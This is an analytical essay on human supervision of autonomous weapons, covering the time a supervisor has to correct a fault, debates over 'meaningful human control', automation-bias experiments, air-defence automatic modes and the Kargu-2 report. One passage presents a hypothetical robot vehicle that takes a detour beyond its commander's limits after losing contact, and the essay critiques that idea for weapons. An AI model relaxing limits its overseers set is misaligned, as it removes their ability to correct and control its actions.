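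The model does not include the probability of the fault, the size of the warheads, the number of people near each target, or the risk that stopping the weapon might let a real attack through. It assumes a new false target every 10 seconds, though few places would have that many. Munitions already in flight when the stop command arrives could add to the total. The results therefore don't predict casualties or show whether using the weapon is a good idea.

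What happens on a lost link depends on the design. Scharre distinguishes three designs for uncrewed vehicles:

- Fail-safe: the vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- Fail-dangerous: the vehicle follows the same rule for attacks, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
- Fail-deadly: the vehicle may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

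The second and third rows of the table describe fail-deadly weapons. A fail-safe weapon would stop choosing new targets as soon as it detected that the link was lost. Even with a working link, a remote supervisor depends on software, and Scharre warns that one hack could both cause wrong strikes and block the command to stop.

### How much time an incoming threat allows

The model treats a long time to correction as a danger. For a defender under attack, waiting for a person's approval is dangerous too.

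Suppose a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 50 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in about 17. The crew has less time to decide, because the ship's own missile or shells must also reach the target. If the crew must destroy the incoming missile at least two kilometres from the ship, they have 43 seconds in the first case and 14 in the second to decide, fire and hit it.

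Several missiles arriving together make this worse. If a human in the loop needs five seconds to approve each shot, only three shots are possible in 17 seconds, and a fourth missile gets through. With a human on the loop, the ship is still defended when the operator is slow or overwhelmed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) gives this as the purpose of the automatic modes in air and missile defences. Scharre counts at least 30 countries whose defences have such modes.

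But a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to recognise and stop a mistake cannot correct anything during that 17-second attack, and can only prevent later mistakes.

A simulation by four master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School shows which decisions people lose first. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) divided missile defence into 17 steps and tested them against three threats. When the threat left almost 59 minutes to respond, people could take every decision. For the 9.7-minute threat, the students first set each step's level of automation according to how risky it seemed to leave that step to a machine, and the defence failed in all 1,000 runs. It succeeded only after they increased automation on six steps, including checking for nearby friendly forces, choosing how to attack and attacking. These were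 among the steps they had rated riskiest to automate. For the 1.5-minute threat, they automated every step.

The students got their figure of about three and a half minutes for each human decision by dividing the 59 minutes by 17, without timing anybody, so the simulation can't show how fast people really are. A trained crew may be much faster at some steps. The result still shows how a deadline can override a designer's view of which decisions people should keep.

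The argument from speed also applies to fewer weapons than its supporters sometimes imply. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases, automatically marks the sky around friendly aircraft as off limits, but a person still confirms each target before the system fires. Scharre finds little need for autonomous weapons against people, because an attacker on foot covers little ground in the time a person takes to approve a shot. For attacks on tanks or radars, the main reason to remove the human is usually that the weapon may lose its link to the operator. Scharre suggests that operators in nearby vehicles could often keep control through short-range links that are hard to jam.

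### Whether control must last through the window

Much of the argument over "meaningful human control" is about whether armed forces need a supervisor at all, given that one may be too slow to matter, or whether careful decisions before activation are enough.

The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", according to a 2016 paper by its managing partner (Moyes, *Key elements of meaningful human control*). *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) derives the idea from two premises. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is widely considered unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates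 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) had already concluded that having a person in or on the loop does not by itself guarantee meaningful control.

Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* calls for human control to continue after a weapon is activated, with mechanisms before, during and after its use. It also calls for people to control attacks at the lowest tactical level, so a general's approval of a whole campaign would not be enough.

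Other supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" require less. Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) lists three components: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough to ensure that their action is lawful, and the weapon's design, testing and training give them effective control over its use. None of these explicitly requires a person to watch the weapon after launch. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven do not require constant operation either. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, summarise their account as having two conditions: the process behind an action must respond to the reasons for and against it, and somebody must own that process. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a test based on time, geography and discernment, and time and geography are dimensions of the window after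 activation.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini find that even supporters of meaningful human control have not settled what it requires. Two governments could both endorse it while one requires a live link to the weapon and the other only a careful launch.

### The argument from human error

The best evidence for concentrating on earlier decisions is the mistakes people make at the last moment. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reviewed recent American operations and found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17 percent) in major combat in Iraq in 2003. In one Afghan case, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week shot at four people on a ridge who turned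 out to be girls cutting grass with sickles.

More time to decide does not always prevent harm. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the drone's video reported that children were present, but the crew did not pass this on to the ground forces, who believed that an attack was coming. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties, even though people were in the loop at every stage.

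CNA therefore wants control across the whole process of choosing targets. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations and planned alternatives to heavy weapons, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under fire. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, apparently without making its missions less effective. CNA concludes that states should focus on reducing mistaken attacks, using whatever combination of humans and machines achieves this.

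This evidence supports better planning, but it does not show that planning can replace control during the window. The soldiers in Afghanistan planned more carefully but still decided whether to fire, and nobody tested the same planning without that final decision. Human control also ended the Uruzgan attack, though late, when the helicopter pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes, realised that they might be women, and stopped firing.

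Scharre describes an even later correction, from the Kosovo war in April 1999. The crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The air operations centre had supplied the coordinates, so the error arose in planning and only somebody watching during the window could correct it.

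Scharre's other reply is that human mistakes tend to differ from one person to the next. Suppose 50 operators each have an independent one in 100 chance of misjudging a certain scene. On average they make half a mistake between them, and the chance that ten or more are wrong together is less than one in a billion. Now suppose 50 weapons run the same program, which has a one in 100 chance of containing a flaw that makes it misjudge that scene. The average is again half a mistake, but there is a one in 100 chance that all 50 weapons are wrong together.

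The reply holds only to the extent that the operators judge independently. Fifty operators who approve whatever the same software recommends will repeat its mistakes, and automation bias makes such approval likely. People can also rely on the same false report, as they did in Uruzgan. A human in the loop protects against a fleet-wide fault only if that person has the time and some separate information to disagree with the machine's recommendation.

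### Commanding a weapon like a subordinate

A newer proposal, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), drops the aim of continuous control and treats the machine more like a junior officer. It argues that meaningful human control fits war badly because the enemy will try to cut the communication links that supervision depends on, and because waiting for a human gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. It notes that the UN expert group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

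Hepworth and colleagues use "mission command" as their model, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. Western armies already work this way, partly because radios fail. They also reject the claim that autonomy leaves nobody responsible, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment.

A fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital illustrates the proposal. The commander orders it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than five percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the detour would add seven percent, and the vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's purpose was to save the soldier. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

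Relaxing its own limits for the sake of the mission is sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon. A drone that did this after losing its link would extend the time before a person regained control, just when nobody could intervene. If those limits covered time or area, relaxing them would also violate Directive 3000.09.

The comparison with a human subordinate is also weakest when the instructions are wrong and contact is lost. A lieutenant out of radio contact who sees that the "enemy" convoy is full of families can hold fire despite orders, but a weapon with a faulty target profile has no separate standard for detecting the error. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and they want to shape a machine's decisions through constraints because it may not always be possible to predict them. Without prediction, however, one of Scharre's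 two parts of control is missing, and losing the communications link removes the other.

Limits set before activation can partly replace a supervisor if the weapon cannot change them. In the model, the 60-second limit halves the number of wrong strikes even when there is no link, and loading three munitions instead of 12 would limit the damage as much as an operator who intervenes within 30 seconds. Both measures work even if nobody foresaw the fault. However, they also stop a weapon that is working properly, so commanders may resist them, and a supervisor who can tell in time whether the weapon is faulty is still useful.

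## Experiments: can a human supervisor intervene in time?

To stop a faulty weapon, a supervisor has to notice the fault, decide to act and get the command through. Engineers and psychologists have tested volunteers on parts of this sequence, mostly with simulated drones and pictures of possible targets. They have also tested the in-the-loop task of catching a wrong target before approving it.

### Approval against veto

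Experiments represent a human in the loop as "management by consent", in which a computer proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. They represent a human on the loop as "management by exception", in which the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. These are steps five and six on a ten-step scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human.

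In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval, veto and manual control with operators who each supervised several simulated drones. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* that approval had advantages over the other two. But in their own experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the veto group did best.

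Twelve people took part at MIT. Nine were officers or officer trainees, and none had operated a military drone. Each supervised four simulated armed drones for two half-hour sessions, with 19 targets to hit on schedule. The plan changed seven times in the quieter session and 13 times in the busier one. The researchers assigned three people to each of four displays:

- a table of targets and times
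- a coloured timeline with the same information
- the timeline, plus warnings about busy periods ahead and suggestions for postponing targets
- the timeline, plus a computer that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action during a countdown of up to 30 seconds

With the first three displays, the operator had to arm and fire every weapon.

In the busier session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group with warnings and suggestions, whose display was the closest to management by consent. The veto group did not score significantly higher than the groups with the plain table or the plain timeline. The group with suggestions did badly because the warnings led its members to keep rearranging the whole schedule when they should have been dealing with the next target, a problem that has little to do with approval. So the experiment doesn't show that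 a veto works better than approval in general, and it contradicts the 2002 result less than it first seems to.

Strikes on cancelled targets matter more for this question than the scores. In both sessions, headquarters sometimes removed a target from the list and sent a red message with a sound alert. The operator then had to make sure that no drone hit that target. Operators failed to prevent a strike eight times, once in the quieter session and seven times in the busier one. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the error rates were about 4 and 19 percent.

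Mitchell and colleagues say in their summary that the veto group destroyed more of these forbidden targets. But their statistical test found no significant difference between the displays, and people who fired by hand from the plain table also seemed to do worse than the other two groups. With three people per display, the test could have detected only a very large difference. Operators did make significantly more wrong strikes when the plan changed more often.

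Tempo should matter most under a veto, because any attack the operator doesn't have time to check goes ahead. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that four drones start a 30-second countdown at the same moment and the operator needs ten seconds to check each target. The operator finishes the third check just as all four drones fire, so the fourth target goes unchecked. If the drones needed approval, the fourth would wait. With only two drones, the operator could check both targets under a veto and have ten seconds left. The length of a veto window therefore means little unless we also know how many weapons each person supervises.

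### Noticing that something is wrong

The MIT researchers also measured how long drones waited for the operator, and why. A drone might wait because the operator was still working out what to do with it, was busy with another drone, or hadn't noticed that it needed anything. Failure to notice accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. Queuing behind another drone accounted for only 5 and 11 percent.

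Most of this delay came before the operator knew they needed to act, so a quicker stop button or a better radio link would have saved very little time. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however good the automation is, because that person still has to keep track of what is happening.

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris described the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people who have only been monitoring an automated system are poorly prepared to take over when it fails. The loop here is mainly what Wilson and colleagues call an information loop, so a supervisor may have a working stop button and not realise when to press it.

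The MIT experiment seems to contradict this, because observers rated the veto group's awareness of the situation highest. But the ratings took into account how long drones waited at targets and how many targets the operator missed through inattention. A computer that fires on schedule prevents most of these lapses, whether or not the operator is paying attention. The researchers also tested awareness directly by asking operators questions during the session, but they dropped this measure when its results didn't match the ratings. The veto group was also about as slow to answer the questions as the people working from the plain table. Mitchell and colleagues think its members had to work harder to keep track of actions they weren't carrying out themselves.

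These experiments provide little evidence about vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Mitchell and colleagues expected boredom and complacency to be a problem under the veto, but their sessions lasted only half an hour, and something happened about every three minutes. An air defence crew may watch an empty screen for far longer before they have to intervene.

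The time a supervisor needs also depends on what they have to do after noticing a problem. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a self-parking car. If the driver sees small children coming, a single command can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the roots of a tree, the driver may have to take the wheel, which requires knowing where the car is heading and what it was about to do. The time drivers need to take back control is therefore a better guide to how long it takes to redirect a missile in flight than to order a gun to cease fire, which is closer to pausing the car.

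### Automation bias

Even a supervisor who is paying attention may trust the machine's output when it is wrong. This automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which the person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which the person follows the machine's bad advice. Experiments on targeting have mostly studied errors of commission, which are easier to set up.

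One early experiment concerned a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The US Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in a single strike, so an operator would need help choosing which one to divert to a newly discovered target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested symbols that ranked three candidate missiles. Using a paper mock-up, 64 engineering students each chose a missile twice, once with the symbols and once without. Half of the students received intelligence in their briefing that the ranking algorithm could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

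The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but their answers were not significantly more accurate. Those who saw a wrong ranking made significantly more mistakes than those who saw a correct one. Part of that difference may have come from the problem itself, because the students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not prove cause and effect. They also cite a cleaner comparison, a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who received correct advice did better than pilots who received none, and pilots who received wrong advice did worse.

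Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In the first of two experiments, 135 people saw a series of eight grey images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify the missing symbol. A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, gave its opinion. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but the participants did not know this.

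When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58 percent of the time and reversed their decision on whether to kill 62 percent of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72 percent of trials, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 54 percent, not much better than chance. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. If they had changed both equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent.

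Holbrook and colleagues stress that they were not trying to model how armed forces identify targets. Participants could not check the robot's assessment because the symbol was gone. They could look at the image for as long as they liked, but doing so gave them no new information. The result is therefore better evidence of what people do when a confident machine contradicts a vague memory than of what they do when they can look again.

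### When people can check the answer

In a second group of experiments, people could check the advice they received. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, then classified ten aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing.

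The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to how beginners in many subjects overestimate their understanding. The fieldwork took place in 2022, however, when far fewer people had used AI.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test on cadets at the US military academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison uses only the easier aircraft, for which anyone who looked carefully could find the right answer. When the AI gave wrong advice, the estimated chance that a person would switch to the wrong answer was 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians,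 after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

These rates look far lower than the 58 percent in the robot experiment, partly because the studies counted different trials. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed with the person. The West Point figures seem to cover all wrong advice, including cases where the person had already made the same mistake and had nothing to change. People may still resist a machine better when they can see the evidence themselves. If so, a supervisor who sees live video of a target is much better placed to reject a wrong recommendation than one who sees only a symbol and a confidence score.

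Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 percent of the easier trials with an AI adviser. They call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include all participants who were right from the start and so had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own answers.

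AI has improved a great deal since most of these experiments, which may make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A later review by Vaccaro and others, described by Wilson and colleagues, covered more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Where the AI was better than the human, adding the human lowered performance.

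Scharre's concern about rare, large failures still applies, even though an army could take this as a reason to remove the human once its target recognition is good enough. An experiment that scores every mistake equally can't show whether preventing those failures is worth a lower average score.

### What helps, and by how much

The most encouraging result on training is that the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Something about the cadets helped, but the experiment can't show that it was their lessons on AI. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but it also gives them basic military training. The cadets were all American, took the test three years after the civilians, and were much better at the task. They got 77 percent of their practice answers right, against 52 percent for the civilians, who were therefore close to guessing. The statistical adjustment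 for practice scores should deal with some of this. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether people were cadets or civilians.

The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. An army would want its soldiers to make this distinction, provided the label is accurate. In the experiment, the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomised that.

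There is less evidence for forced review, although the idea is popular. One version makes people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. All the participants in the robot and aircraft experiments did this, and many still gave up correct answers. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear how much committing first helped. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti favour designs that require people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

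Another option is to give the operator less advice. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next Tomahawk prototype would do the tedious work of finding which missiles could reach the new target, but would leave the operator to choose among them without a ranking. This gives up the ranking's one clear benefit, which was speed. Sarter and Schroeder drew a similar lesson from the pilots. They favored displays that describe the situation over displays that recommend an action, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

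The evidence for giving each person fewer weapons is indirect. All the MIT operators had four drones, and the experiment varied how often those drones needed attention. Raising the number of changes of plan from seven to 13 increased wrong strikes from one to seven. Halving the number of drones would presumably also reduce the load, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

Herrmann proposes an interface designed for intervention. It would show the parts of the process that matter, suggest what the user could do, and let the user start, end or undo an intervention quickly. Besides an emergency stop, it would offer options such as a pause after which the system resumes by itself. A pause could make weapon operators more willing to intervene when they have doubts, since they would not have to abandon the mission. But a weapon that resumes firing by itself reopens the window after activation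 without a new human decision, so a designer would do better to require one. Herrmann's proposal is a concept, and he does not test it on weapons.

Neither better interfaces nor better training fully prevents automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that displays contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. It also compares the US Army's Patriot missile batteries with the Navy's Aegis ships and finds that an organisation's training, doctrine and procedures can build in the bias. It concludes that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, though accidents remain possible.

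### Students, cadets and crews under fire

Trained crews differ from these volunteers in some ways that would help them and others that would hinder them. Crews know their equipment and practise together, and several people may be watching the same target. The MIT participants had about two hours of training, and the students with the paper mock-up had an hour and a half. Professionals would very likely perform better at the mechanical parts of the job.

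But the volunteers also had an easier time in some ways. Nobody was shooting at them, they were not tired, and a mistake had little consequence for them. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course grade, and the best performer at MIT won 50 dollars. A crew that fears an incoming missile has a strong reason to let the weapon fire.

The machines in these experiments were also wrong far more often than any weapon an army would knowingly field. The robot's opinions were random, and about half of the AI's advice on aircraft was wrong. If Lyell and Coiera are right that consistent accuracy makes people less careful, a crew whose system has been right a thousand times may be worse at catching the next error than a student whose adviser is wrong half the time. The laboratory percentages are therefore poor estimates for a real crew, and it isn't clear whether they are too high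 or too low. The mechanisms behind them should carry over better. People will still struggle to notice what they aren't looking for and to reject advice they can't check.

None of the experiments had a weapon make one wrong strike after another until the supervisor stopped it. The strike-count model requires the time from the start of a fault to an effective command, but the experiments measured only parts of that time.

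### Opinions about oversight

Other researchers have asked soldiers what kind of oversight they want. In 2024, Lushenko and Sparrow published a survey of American cadets about AI in future wars. In 2025, Lushenko published a conjoint experiment in the US military, a survey in which people judge invented cases that differ in several features at once. According to Kahn and colleagues, this research shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

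Such surveys are useful for predicting which weapons officers will accept, and what rules they might support. They don't measure whether an officer would catch a mistake. The West Point experiment shows the difference, because it recorded both opinions and behaviour:

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Agree minus disagree that AI has many beneficial uses | +87.7 points | +72.5 points |
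| Agree minus disagree that AI is more accurate than people | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |
| Estimated chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two groups had almost the same overall trust in AI, but the civilians were more than twice as likely to follow wrong advice. Answers to the question about accuracy matched this behaviour better, but only at the group level. Kahn and colleagues found that people's general beliefs about AI did not significantly predict which individuals would follow wrong advice.

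People may also misjudge how a machine affects them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. None mentioned following the AI blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer people would die. Those may well have been their real reasons, but someone swayed by the AI could write the same thing in good faith, so written answers can't show whether it influenced them. The robot experiment could detect influence because it recorded each person's answer before and after the robot spoke.

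## Weapons in service: how long they act without fresh human input

The volunteers in those experiments supervised simulated weapons for half an hour at a time. Armed forces have used weapons with automatic modes since at least 1980, when the US Navy's Phalanx gun became operational. *Hands on the Trigger*, by the American policy group ARI (2026), lists Phalanx, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, and loitering munitions like the Harpy as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human firing each shot. How long they can act without fresh human input depends heavily on those conditions, which armed forces rarely publish.

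### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

An air defence system links radars, a command computer and launchers. When a radar detects an object, the computer works out the object's speed and course and checks whether it is inside a zone where the system may fire. Some systems also send a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them. Who decides to fire depends on the mode.

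In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In semi-automatic mode, the computer proposes a target and prepares the shot, and the operator approves or refuses it. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) call both modes "manual" because a human is in the loop either way. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its preset parameters unless an operator aborts the attack in time. Switching to automatic therefore counts as activation, and the window stays open until the crew switches back or the ammunition runs out.

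Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the gun automatically searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives its rate of fire as 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, whether it fires autonomously or under manual command. This is 50 to 75 rounds a second, so if a supervisor takes two seconds to react to a mistake, the gun may fire up to 150 more rounds.

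General Dynamics OTS (2017), one of the companies behind Phalanx, called the gun the only ship-defence weapon of its kind in service capable of "completely autonomous" operation from search to kill assessment. But Bode and Watts report that analysts widely credit other weapons of the same generation, such as the Russian AK-630M gun, with fully automatic tracking and targeting. They also point out that "autonomous" can mean that a weapon works without the rest of the air defence network. A brochure using the word this way is describing how the radars are connected, but a reader could easily think it describes what the crew does.

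Phalanx began as a defence against missiles and aircraft, but the Block 1B version has an infrared camera and can also fire at helicopters and fast boats. *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations where operators can identify such targets by eye before engaging them. Visual identification matters more for boats than for missiles, because a small boat may be carrying fishermen.

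Britain also uses Phalanx, and a British minister described its operation quite differently in 2014. In a written answer that Bode and Watts quote, Lord Astor of Hever said Phalanx was an exception to the rule that humans acquire all targets, but that a human must still authorise the release of weapons. This could mean that British crews approve each engagement, which would put them in the loop, or that somebody switches the gun to automatic, in which case one authorisation covers every shot until they switch it back.

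C-RAM is the land version of Phalanx, used to defend bases. By Scharre's account, a person confirms each target, so the window covers a single engagement. But Bode and Watts cite a British doctrine document which says that Phalanx in automatic mode can destroy incoming rockets "within very limited parameters". This suggests that some crews use the land version with a human on the loop. A base may have good reason to keep the human in the loop, since friendly helicopters fly over it all day, while a warship under attack at sea usually has fewer friendly aircraft overhead.

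Aegis and Patriot use missiles to defend much larger areas. Aegis, a warship's whole combat system, connects the ship's radar to its weapons and can reportedly track over a hundred targets at once. Bode and Watts say it can run in automatic mode in certain circumstances. Patriot is a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. According to one description they quote, only the final launch decision requires a human, which corresponds to semi-automatic mode. But John Hawley, an expert on Patriot, thinks engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a human in the loop. A Patriot crew may therefore approve each shot at an aircraft but only supervise shots at ballistic missiles. Crews of both systems have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft by mistake.

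The rules of engagement, which tell a crew when it may use each mode, are mostly secret and change with the situation. Bode and Watts acknowledge that a system may have an automatic mode that its owner does not use. RTX reports that a Phalanx stopped a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, but an outsider can't tell from an interception whether a sailor approved the shot.

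### How the operator's part in air defence shrank

In the Second World War, gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight calculated how far ahead of an aircraft to aim, but the gunner still pointed and fired the gun. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles later left less time to react. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles. The attack increased navies' concern that their defences reacted too slowly, and Phalanx was one of the results.

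CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, describes a similar change in command systems. At first, operators of SAGE, an early American air defence network, ordered the appropriate weapons to engage. Later the network could send updates directly to the weapons with no human in between, and the United States eventually fielded weapons that automated every step of an engagement.

Bode and Watts argue that each upgrade automated a little more of the work, until the operator had moved from active control to passive supervision. They call the operator's remaining job minimal but impossibly complex. The operator does little most of the time, yet must understand the situation well enough to overrule the computer within seconds. For five of the short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir-S1, they found reported response times of about six seconds from detecting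 a target to engaging it. For the longer-range Russian S-400, the reported time was nine or ten seconds, with up to 36 targets at once. People who worked on an Indian missile defence system described it as so automated that a human might be needed only to abort an interception.

The window after activation can be far longer than the time a supervisor has to prevent a particular shot. If a crew leaves a gun in automatic mode for a four-hour watch, the window is four hours, but a supervisor has about six seconds to stop any one engagement. Bode and Watts recorded response times partly because the data existed. In a footnote, they mention a concern about how long a system stays switched on and how many targets it can engage before the next human intervention. Those are two of the three dimensions of the window, and they measure neither in their catalogue.

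Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions. That seems right for a single six-second engagement but less convincing for the operation as a whole, because the crew still chooses the mode, sets the parameters and can stop the gun after a first mistake. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Bode and Watts both want a new treaty, but they disagree on this point. In 2020 the Campaign found that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control, since they have tight parameters, target munitions and allow a human override. Bode and Watts reply that navies and armies have quietly established a low standard for human involvement that may carry over to other weapons.

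Upgrades can also give operators more information. Thales, the maker of the French Crotale system, added an infrared camera. It says the camera lets the crew tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, while radar shows only that something is flying. This is a manufacturer's claim, but it is consistent with the experiments in which people resisted wrong advice better when they could see the evidence.

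### Harpy and the loitering munitions that followed

A loitering munition flies in search of targets, whereas a ship's gun can fire only at what comes near the ship. Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 of these munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. Manufacturers sell most of them as having a human in the loop, meaning that the operator watches through a camera, authorises the strike over a two-way link and can call it off if the situation changes. Used as advertised, such a munition may search for an hour but act without fresh human input for only the few seconds of its final dive.

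The Israeli Harpy is one of an older generation of weapons developed in the 1980s and early 1990s to destroy radars. Launching it activates it, and its target profile is a radar's emissions. The user knows that radars are in the area but not exactly where, because the enemy can move them. Based on Scharre and Horowitz's flight times, its window is about 36 times as long as the HARM missile's, but it can still strike only once. Its target profile also makes the long window less dangerous than it would be for a weapon that targets lorries, since few civilians own anything resembling an air defence radar. However, a seeker that follows radar signals can't detect people standing next to the antenna.

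The Harpy is the standard example of a weapon with a human out of the loop. But Bode and Watts, citing the ICRC, say it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode. There is therefore good evidence of the Harpy's capabilities, but much weaker evidence of how much autonomy its users have allowed it.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. During the Libyan civil war, forces of the Government of National Accord, which had Turkish military support, broke out of Tripoli and pursued the retreating troops of their rival Khalifa Haftar. The claim comes from the UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage.

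The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The word "or" leaves open which kind of drone made the attacks. "Programmed to" describes a setting, and a drone that doesn't require a link may still have had one. The phrase "remotely engaged" could even suggest an operator at a distance. The panel does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out, but many later retellings are more definite.

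STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The denial is also hard to evaluate, because a company has reason to advertise autonomy to buyers and to play it down after a UN report. On the ICRC blog (2023), Bode and Watts use the Kargu-2 to warn that much of what outsiders know about loitering munitions comes from a few sources, often linked to manufacturers, and may serve commercial interests. They also quote the chief executive of AeroVironment, who said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", a claim that may be true but also advertises the company's product.

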